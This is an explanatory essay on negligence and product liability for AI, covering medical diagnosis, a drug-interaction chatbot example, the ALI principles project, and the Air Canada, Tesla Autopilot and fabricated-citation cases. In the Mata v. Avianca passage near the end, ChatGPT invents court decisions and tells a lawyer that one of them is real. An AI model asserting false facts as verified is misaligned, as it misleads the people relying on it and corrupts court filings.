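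Suppose, for illustration, that the usual treatment fails 30 patients in 100, and an unusual treatment that an AI recommends would fail only 10. If a doctor gives all 100 the usual treatment, 30 are harmed, but none can show that the doctor departed from custom. Following the AI would harm only 10, but the doctor would face more claims because all 10 could show a departure, even though the AI's advice gave every patient a better chance of successful treatment.

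Price and colleagues expected this to change in stages. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that doctors would be able to cite an AI's advice in their defence well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it. Jurors may already give that defence more weight than legal doctrine does. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) tested this possibility in a randomised trial.

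### Will superior AI become obligatory?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned that malpractice law will require the use of an AI once it is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. Hospitals that relied on people instead would face claims, and a doctor who overrode the AI would take a "terrible malpractice risk".

Froomkin and colleagues thought that relying on machines for diagnosis could eventually make medicine worse. Hospitals would need fewer diagnosticians and train fewer of them. New medical records would mostly contain the machines' own diagnoses, leaving little independent data for improving the systems or finding their mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues therefore proposed that the standard of care require a doctor's meaningful participation.

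They recognised that their proposal might harm some patients in the meantime. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than people. Doctors who take part to preserve their skills may therefore overrule some of the AI's correct diagnoses.

An AI's better average also doesn't make every override careless. In the earlier decision-theory example, the software was more accurate overall, but the radiologist was right in 8 out of 10 disagreements when confident. Berz similarly argues that a patient would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for the particular case, patient and doctor. But the imprecise estimates for individual bail judges suggest that a doctor may find it just as hard to justify an override by pointing to past results.

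### Conditions for a duty to rely

Berz argues that accuracy alone cannot create a duty to use an AI or to follow it. A duty to use one requires three things:

- regulators have approved the system for that use;
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it;
- doctors know in advance what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.

A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires an explanation that the doctor can test against the patient's condition, such as a highlighted region on a scan. If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice should have to give a reason. The doctor could justify the departure by showing that the patient was unlike those the system was designed for, but not by citing general unease. Berz would let courts presume negligence when a doctor departs from such guidance without a good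 reason, whereas the US restatement does not let a guideline establish a breach.

Following an endorsed system is reasonable at first sight, but a doctor might still be negligent for using it outside its intended scope or accepting an output that conflicts with other tests. Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further when the consequences are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output.

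The requirement for an explanation is questionable. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, and Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. Berz acknowledges that they can overwhelm users. An explanation may help a doctor justify a decision in court without improving it.

Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing every detail of how they work, but Berz replies that drugs have met clear standards of safety and effectiveness and that the validation of AI offers no comparable assurance. In one study Berz cites, models for hospital use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. If AI tools had to pass equally demanding trials, explaining every output would be less necessary.

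### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which Berz cites, objects more broadly that negligence law is a poor fit for users of opaque systems. The law expects people to guard against harm they can foresee, and these users cannot foresee when the system will go wrong.

English law partly answers this objection, because a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. A radiologist knows that the software misses some bleeds, even without knowing which. The Hand formula likewise uses the error rate for a class of cases, so a user who knows that rate can decide when to check. But the objection holds if the software has started missing more bleeds since the hospital replaced its scanner and nobody has told the radiologist. The radiologist cannot reasonably guard against an increase that only the hospital or the maker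 could have detected.

### The theories and current diagnostic results

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests, and the physicians had reference materials. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

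On the emergency cases, a physician who always adopted the system's answer would have made 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If each wrong diagnosis cost only $1,000, using the system would be worth up to $330 per case. These results strengthen Price and colleagues' concern, because doctors who used such a system only to confirm their own views would lose most of this benefit.

These results also meet Froomkin and colleagues' condition of demonstrable superiority, at least for generalists working on simulated cases. But their prediction about the law does not yet follow, because treatment strategies often work less well in practice than in early evaluations, as they note. A court would want evidence from real patients. Under Berz's conditions, a high score creates no duty without approval, endorsement and transparency, though with a gap this large, patients stand to lose a lot from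 waiting for them. On Selbst's objection, doctors can now foresee that about one in five of the system's answers to typical emergency cases will be wrong, but they cannot tell which ones from the overall score.

The Swedish screening trial gives stronger support for a duty to adopt AI, because it randomised real patients and found more cancers with fewer readings. But the trial tested a way of organising screening, so it supports a duty on the programme to consider adopting AI rather than a duty on each radiologist to accept every flag. Radiologists have more reason to check a flag than to obey it, since a check can be worthwhile even when most flags are false.

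### What the deploying organisation owes

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner was liable for failing to supply working radios. A duty to adopt AI would likewise fall mainly on hospitals, which decide what equipment their doctors have. The burden of adoption includes compliance as well as the purchase price. Berz reports that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI system and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

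A hospital that adopts a system can measure error rates that no single doctor could. Suppose it screens 100,000 patients a year with the AI in the earlier example, and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The AI would miss 300 more cases a year, costing $30 million if doctors caught none of them. An audit that costs $100,000 a year and prevents that loss is worthwhile if the chance of such a fall in any year is above one in 300. A doctor who sees 1,000 of those patients would have three more missed cases and might never hear about them. Under the formula, a hospital can therefore be negligent for failing to audit the AI even when a doctor who accepts its all-clear is not.

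Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) lists validation, staff training, consent procedures and auditing among a hospital's responsibilities. Validation should cover the hospital's own patients because, as the example shows, a change in prevalence can alter which results need checking. Doctors also need the findings in a form they can use, including which groups of patients, if any, the system performs badly for.

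A hospital also controls how much time its staff have for checking. If it gives a radiologist so many scans that a second look at one delays urgent care for another patient, the radiologist may be acting reasonably by skipping the second look, but the hospital may have been unreasonable to set that schedule. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one before the Tempe crash, in which the operator failed to watch the road.

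Hospitals can plan for disagreements between doctors and AI. Berz suggests a second medical opinion, or automatic human review when the risk is high or the system has low confidence. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) calls on medical societies to write guidelines on when a doctor is justified in overruling an AI. Under the US restatement, a doctor who complied with such a guideline could cite it to defend overruling the AI.

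Records matter because a court may have to reconstruct what the system displayed and why the doctor accepted or rejected it. In *Keefe* (2010), the English Court of Appeal treated an injured worker's evidence more favourably because the shipping company had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a court refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because the defendant had no duty to keep it. Berz argues that a hospital that fails to keep AI outputs it is required to keep could face an inference like the one in *Keefe*.

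Such disputes may arise soon. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, and that the reason be something other than the fact that the system gave it.

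The record also preserves any flag that a doctor overrode, and a patient's lawyer could present that flag as a warning. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics he doubts that courts will soon accept an AI's output as proof of what the doctor should have done. He thinks the AI itself would first have to become the standard of care.

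## Legal theory: the care owed by makers of opaque systems

A doctor's notes can show what an AI recommended and why the doctor accepted it, but not why the AI recommended it. A patient who sues the AI's maker for negligence may therefore have to prove that the maker was careless when nobody can explain the recommendation that caused the harm.

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding, but the chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. The user follows the advice and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

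Before release, the maker tested the chatbot on 1,000 questions about dangerous drug combinations, and the chatbot failed to warn about 20 of them. An automatic check against a database of known interactions would have caught 15 of the 20, but the maker did not add one.

### Foreseeability

Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that foreseeability requires only that makers, like users, could have foreseen the general kind of harm. The user therefore does not have to show that the maker could have predicted this particular answer. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor who is helping to draft principles on AI liability for the American Law Institute, takes a similar view in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast interview. His example is a diagnostic model trained only on white men. Its maker can foresee that it will do badly for other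 patients without knowing which tumours it will miss.

The chatbot's maker knew from its tests that the system missed about one dangerous drug combination in 50. The maker could therefore foresee that some users would take harmful combinations, even if it did not know that warfarin and ibuprofen would be one of them.

Choi considers it careless to release a volatile AI system without proper controls, and so is unpersuaded by the argument that the AI's behaviour was so unpredictable that the AI, not its maker, caused the harm. The maker has a better argument if another company retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

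### Breach

The user must also identify something a careful maker would have done differently. Several companies may have worked on the chatbot, and Geistfeld would base each company's duties on what it controls. Only the developer of the underlying general-purpose model chooses its original training data. A company that adapts the model for medical questions is responsible for the data it adds, and the company that runs the service is usually best placed to monitor it. A claim that nobody monitored the chatbot's answers could therefore fail against a developer that never saw them.

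Whether the missing database check was careless depends partly on how many users follow wrong answers. Suppose the chatbot receives 1 million questions a year about dangerous combinations, so that the check would prevent 15,000 wrong answers at a cost of $1 million a year. Suppose also that 2 per cent of users who act on a wrong answer suffer an injury costing $20,000.

| Share of users who act on a wrong answer | Injuries prevented | Harm prevented |
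|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $600,000 |
| 50% | 150 | $3 million |

Under the Hand formula, leaving out the check is reasonable in the first case and negligent in the second. A maker that expects most users to ask a pharmacist is assuming the first case applies. It needs evidence for that assumption, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they saw.

Careful testing has to include users. A maker that tested only the model would miss the problem Blanchard and colleagues describe, in which people using language models did worse on medical scenarios than the models alone.

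General warnings do little to change behaviour, as Blanchard and colleagues found, and US product law generally expects makers to remove a danger where they reasonably can, not just warn about it. Telling users to check medical answers with a professional may therefore not be enough to defend the maker. Many chatbots no longer give such warnings. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, Etkin and Joralemon report that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26 per cent in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025.

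### Causation

The user must then show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the injury. Test results can give an estimate:

chance that a precaution would have prevented the error = errors it removes ÷ errors without it

For the database check, this is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent that civil courts usually require. Courts are often reluctant to decide an individual case on a statistic alone, but here they would not need to, because an expert can look up warfarin and ibuprofen in the database and see whether the check would have produced a warning.

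It is harder to prove that better training would have helped. Suppose the user argues that a careful maker would have trained the chatbot on more medical data, and that a retrained version misses 12 of the 1,000 combinations instead of 20. That reduces the misses by 40 per cent, which is less than half, so the claim seems to fail.

However, retraining can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. If 3 of the retrained version's 12 errors are new, it repeats only 9 of the original 20. Retraining has then removed 11 of them, or 55 per cent, and the claim can succeed. The user therefore needs the results for each question, not just the two totals. Putting the user's own question to both versions many times would be better still, because a chatbot's answers can vary. But somebody would first have to train the second version, which may be too expensive for one injured person.

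Geistfeld compares the problem to cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, in which experts may know how much an exposure raises the risk of cancer but not which patients it made ill. Geistfeld argues that the maker's duty of care is meaningless if the rules of proof prevent every claimant from establishing causation. But courts can't simply excuse claimants from proving their case. Some US courts take a middle course in medical cases and award damages in proportion to the patient's lost chance of recovery.

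A user who sues over a missing warning must also show that a warning would have changed what they did, and the evidence that people ignore general warnings counts against them. The same evidence helps a user who argues that the maker should have fixed the chatbot instead of warning about it.

### Evidence in place of an explanation

All of these arguments require records, but none requires anyone to explain the chatbot's answer. Test results show what the maker knew before release. A log shows the question, the answer and the version of the model that produced it, all of which an expert needs to rerun the conversation reliably. Other companies' products can also be evidence. If a rival chatbot checks a database and warns about ibuprofen, its maker has shown that the precaution is practical.

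The maker holds most of this evidence and may have a reason not to create it. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper on this problem. A company needs to investigate the root cause of a fault to fix it, but a written investigation can help claimants prove that the company was at fault or its design defective. Celone and colleagues argue that companies therefore document too few incidents, which slows safety work and leaves their boards poorly informed. Inferences against companies with missing records, like the one in *Keefe*, can reduce the incentive to avoid documentation, and new EU rules on disclosure and presumptions address the same problem.

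#### Inferring negligence from the accident

An accident can itself be evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to answer the claim. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It traditionally requires that the accident be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

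An ordinary chatbot error may not meet the first condition, because even a careful maker's chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose that careful makers' chatbots receive 900,000 of every million questions about dangerous combinations and miss 5 in 1,000, while careless makers' chatbots receive the other 100,000 and miss 20 in 1,000. The careful makers' chatbots will miss 4,500 and the careless makers' chatbots 2,000. Careful design would have prevented 1,500 of these 6,500 misses, or 23 per cent, so a miss alone does not suggest negligence.

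The inference of carelessness is stronger for errors that careful makers almost never allow. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the prescribed dose of warfarin, and that such errors occur once in 100,000 questions with a careful maker and once in 1,000 with a careless one. If careful makers' chatbots answered 900,000 questions and careless makers' answered 100,000, they would make 9 and 100 such errors respectively. Carelessness would account for 99 of the 109 errors, or 91 per cent, since a careful maker's chatbot would still have made one error in the 100,000 questions that the careless makers' chatbots answered.

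The control requirement is also hard to meet when one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third ran the service. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court allowed a patient injured under anaesthetic to use the inference of negligence against everyone involved in his care, because he could not know which of them was responsible. A chatbot user could make the same argument, but the companies might reply that, unlike a hospital's staff, they never worked together.

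### Four yardsticks for breach

Courts could judge the maker by how carefully it developed the chatbot, or judge the chatbot by its answer. Each approach has two main versions.

#### The reasonable developer

Under the ordinary negligence standard, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. According to Choi, a hobbyist and a paid expert building the same kind of model would have to meet the same standard. Both must know commonly used techniques but need not adopt research that is not yet well established. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is too lax. But software experts have long disagreed about which methods are reasonable, and Choi finds early official standards for AI too vague to settle the question.

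#### The reasonable person

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes judging a system's act as if a person had done it. The maker would have to prove that its system is safer on average than a person. A maker that proved this would be liable only when the system did something that would be negligent in a person, however well or badly the maker had designed it. A maker that failed to prove it would be strictly liable. Strict liability would also return if, for example, the maker of a self-driving car had predicted one death every 200 million miles but claimants showed that there was one every 50 million.

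This test avoids the problem of opacity, because courts already judge people's conduct without observing their thoughts. Geistfeld makes the same point and thinks human care is a plausible standard for AI agents that replace human labour in online dealings. But a court must choose which person to compare the system with. A pharmacist who gave the chatbot's answer would be negligent, while a well-read friend might not be. Etkin and Joralemon propose clinical standards as the benchmark for drug advice, and note that no court has yet defined a reasonable AI system.

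#### Comparable systems

Abbott thinks courts should eventually compare computers with other computers, once computers have become much safer than people. If a court used the best system as the standard, every other maker would be in breach whenever its system made an error that the best one avoided. If it used the average system, a mistake that most systems make would not be a breach. Such shared mistakes are plausible because, as Choi notes, commercial developers use fairly similar methods.

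#### The professional developer

Choi's other proposal is to treat AI developers like doctors or lawyers. A developer who followed an accepted school of practice would not be negligent, much as under *Bolam*. This would allow different methods while the field is changing, but still permit claims over practices that nobody defends. Expert witnesses would also have to describe the industry's customs in public.

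The proposal is awkward because American law has been moving away from judging doctors by custom. According to Sharma (2025), Choi also has doubts about it. Sharma would go further and license AI engineers, arguing that a new standard of care would do little to change how companies develop AI unless the profession also had institutions to govern itself.

#### One error under four tests

Suppose most chatbots give the same wrong answer about ibuprofen, and a respected group of developers considers database checks unnecessary. The first column of results shows how the four tests apply to these facts. In the second, the maker had added the database check, but the database did not include this combination. In the third, the maker had not added the check, and the combination is so obscure that a competent pharmacist could miss it, though the database and most other chatbots would have caught it.

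| Yardstick | Original facts | Check added but failed | Obscure combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable developer | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Reasonable person (a pharmacist) | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Comparable systems (the average) | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Professional developer | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The first row assumes that half of users act on wrong answers, which makes the check worth its cost. The second row assumes that the maker has proved the chatbot safer on average than a pharmacist. Without that proof, the maker would be strictly liable in all three cases.

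Abbott's test is more lenient than strict liability, but in the second column a maker is liable even though it took every reasonable precaution. The maker in the third column left out a worthwhile precaution and is not liable. A test based on output therefore makes a claim easier to prove but does not reliably identify careless makers.

### Warning the doctor or the patient

Makers of prescription drugs in the United States usually do not have to warn patients directly. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor is enough, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable. The maker of an AI tool for doctors could argue that the same rule should apply to its product.

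The argument fails when no doctor is involved. Etkin and Joralemon point out that people who ask a chatbot about drug interactions receive clinical advice from a system no clinician oversees. A warning in a manual for hospitals cannot protect someone who asks about ibuprofen at home.

Courts have already made exceptions for drugs on similar grounds. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's supreme court held that a company that advertised a contraceptive directly to consumers could not rely on the doctrine to avoid warning them. The institute's restatement of product liability law also requires a maker to warn patients directly when it has reason to know that doctors will not be able to reduce the risk. That rule might cover a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions without a doctor reading the replies.

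Even when a doctor is involved, the doctrine assumes that the doctor will exercise independent judgment. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on that assumption, even for very experienced radiologists. A maker that knows of such results might have to do more than tell doctors that its system can be wrong.

A direct warning to patients may not be enough either, since people often ignore general warnings. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that chatbots answer questions about drugs with accurate information on risks and referrals to specialists. They do not want chatbots to refuse all such questions, because users might turn to worse sources.

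### When care cannot remove the risk

Suppose the maker adds the database check and no further precaution is worth its cost. The chatbot still misses 5 dangerous combinations in 1,000. If half of users act on wrong answers, these misses cause 50 injuries and $1 million of harm a year. The maker has not been negligent, so the injured users bear the loss under the ordinary standard, whereas the maker would pay under strict liability.

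Under strict liability, the maker would pay claims rather than buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. But the price of the service would reflect the harm it causes, and the maker would gain from discovering new precautions that no claimant could have known to demand. Choi cautions that this second benefit depends on whether developers can find such precautions at a reasonable cost. If they can't, strict liability only penalises them for releasing the system, though Choi adds that people who think AI is not ready for release may want that.

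*Just Strict Liability* argues for strict liability on grounds of fairness. It holds that when people hand a task to a machine that cannot perceive or respond as a human would, they no longer personally exercise care toward others, so they should compensate anyone the machine harms, even if delegating the task was reasonable. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi also favours strict liability for now, but would return to ordinary or professional negligence standards once AI work becomes an established part of society.

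#### Product liability

Product liability is often less strict than it sounds. Choi observes that most US product liability law now depends on reasonableness. Claimants who allege a defective design often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Peck thinks it senseless to make an injured person examine and improve on millions of lines of code, and predicts that courts will instead ask how much safety consumers could reasonably expect. The chatbot's user might have a strong claim under that test, because people can reasonably expect a system that answers questions about drugs to account for a common interaction.

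The claim may fail earlier if the chatbot's answer does not count as a product. Geistfeld says courts in early social media cases treated the content of information as a service, governed by negligence, and its delivery as more like a product. That distinction helps little with a chatbot, because everything it produces is information.

#### Innovation

Abbott's main objection to strict liability is that it can discourage machines that are safer than people. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 accidents of equal cost, 30 of them through negligence, while self-driving cars would cause only 40. A strictly liable maker would pay for all 40 accidents, 10 more than the human drivers pay for, even though its cars cause fewer accidents.

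The effect disappears if people are negligent in more than 40 of their 100 accidents. Abbott cites a figure that 94 per cent of crashes involve human error. Not every error is negligent, but if even half of those crashes involved negligence, a strictly liable maker would still pay less than human drivers do. The objection is stronger for tasks in which people cause much harm without being negligent.

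Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* warns that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. Geistfeld agrees that liability could make the world less safe if it held back useful AI, but wants rules that specifically discourage unsafe practices. Geistfeld expects that targeted strict liability will be necessary where opacity really does prevent proof.

#### Insurance

Supporters of strict liability often argue that makers can insure themselves and spread the cost of injuries among their customers. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that wider liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. That could be a reason to limit strict liability to cases where negligence is unusually hard to prove. A professional standard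 would also create an insurance problem. No malpractice insurance for AI developers existed when Choi wrote in 2024, so insurers would have had to guess at prices.

#### Users' own fault

Under strict liability, the maker need not always pay for the whole loss, because courts can reduce damages if users contributed to their own injuries. Under the comparative negligence rule that California adopted in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), a user who followed a chatbot's advice but was 30 per cent at fault for ignoring a warning on the ibuprofen packet would receive $14,000 of a $20,000 loss. The maker could not assume that every user who trusted the chatbot was careless, because the maker may have designed it to be trusted.

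Robinette reports that Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose applying different rules to different uses of AI. A court might then apply negligence to the chatbot and strict liability to another system.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute is trying to work out how existing law applies to such cases in its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its council approved in October 2024. The institute chose to write "principles" because there were too few court decisions on AI to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would include the bleeding stomach but not a defamatory answer. Its advisers include judges, law professors, practising lawyers, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

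The project is still at an early stage. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) describes a second preliminary draft, which project participants discussed in June 2026. The draft has sections on AI models and systems and on the difference between products and services, but does not yet define a defect. Members did not vote on any part of the project at their annual meeting in May, and the institute scheduled another project meeting for 30 October.

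In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview, Geistfeld said the drafters were starting with the companies that provide AI and would deal with its users later. They had not yet studied causation in depth, though Geistfeld expected it to be among the hardest and most contentious issues. The project could easily take a decade, but courts sometimes cite the institute's preliminary drafts, so it may influence cases much sooner.

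## What courts have decided

While the institute drafts its principles, courts have already ruled on an airline's chatbot, a driver-assistance system and lawyers' research tools. These rulings differ in weight because a judge gives reasons that other courts can examine, whereas a jury gives a verdict with almost no reasons. Pending claims contain only allegations.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of when the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

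The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

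The tribunal found all five and awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

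The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. One click would have revealed the contradiction, so a court using the Hand formula might have asked why Moffatt did not check. The tribunal instead asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to think the page was more accurate than the chatbot, and so had no sign that the chatbot's answer was likely to be wrong.

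The decision gives little guidance on how carefully a company must test a chatbot. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without naming any precaution the airline should have taken. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot even used AI. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

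Other courts do not have to follow the decision. The tribunal relied on written evidence. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee appeared for the airline. In a comment to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

### A driver who expected the car to stop

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles per hour on that road and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

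In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims a jury should hear. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), she had to view disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, but the two sides agreed on many of the facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. In three months McGee, the driver, had collected 23 "strikeouts", which suspended Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive.

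The two claims that reached the jury were for strict product liability, not negligence. Bloom had dismissed claims for negligent misrepresentation and a manufacturing defect. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was not as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

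#### The driver's fault and the maker's

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee accepted that driving safely was his responsibility, and he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash. They did not have to rule out every chance that McGee would have been distracted anyway. Their experts said that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had restricted where the system worked and monitored drivers better.

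The plaintiffs could make this case without explaining the software, because anyone could see that Autopilot worked on a county road, a type of road it was not intended for according to the manual, and that a driver could cancel a strikeout in moments. One of the plaintiffs' experts could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because the systems depended on one another in opaque ways.

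Tesla also had data showing that McGee himself repeatedly stopped paying attention, whereas most makers know only how users behave on average. An expert for the plaintiffs proposed disabling the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements.

#### The danger that needed a warning

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether drivers would recognise it. Tesla's chief executive had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

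McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A driver can understand their duty and still overestimate the machine, and reminding them to take responsibility does not correct the overestimate.

The parties disputed whether McGee had read the owner's manual. In Florida, an inadequate-warning claim normally fails if the user never read the warning, unless the maker's fault prevented them from reading it. In *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Stempel (2025) reports that the claim survived partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

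#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million and describes it as the first to find Autopilot defective. Tesla's part was smaller, because McGee's share of the blame reduced what it had to pay in compensation:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both plaintiffs, before dividing fault | about $129 million |
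| Tesla's 33 per cent | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | about $243 million |

McGee was not a defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

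Business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, the plaintiffs said three safeguards were missing: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that none of these was customary in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars stop for nonexistent threats and risk being hit from behind.

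That last objection is plausible but applies to only one of the three safeguards. The argument from custom is also weaker for the limits on location. The plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already restricted where drivers could use Super Cruise, and US accident investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. As with the tugs' radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, one company's use of a safeguard suggests that it was practical, even if most of the industry had not adopted it.

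Opponents of the verdict also object to the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

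Even if the verdict survives, it will not establish which safeguard a careful maker must include, because the jury did not explain its decision. The jury could award compensation without finding Tesla careless, but under Florida law the punitive award required a finding of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have been stricter with lawyers than the tribunal was with Moffatt. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and did not realise that it could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

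Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The fine depended on his finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by standing by the citations after others questioned them and by making misleading statements to the court. *Mata* therefore does not show that an honest failure to check would have led to the same penalty.

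The English High Court put more weight on the failure to check in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim for housing. She denied using AI improperly, and the court did not accept her account of where the citations came from. In the second case, a solicitor had filed research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

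The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it, whether they or someone else did the research. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough.

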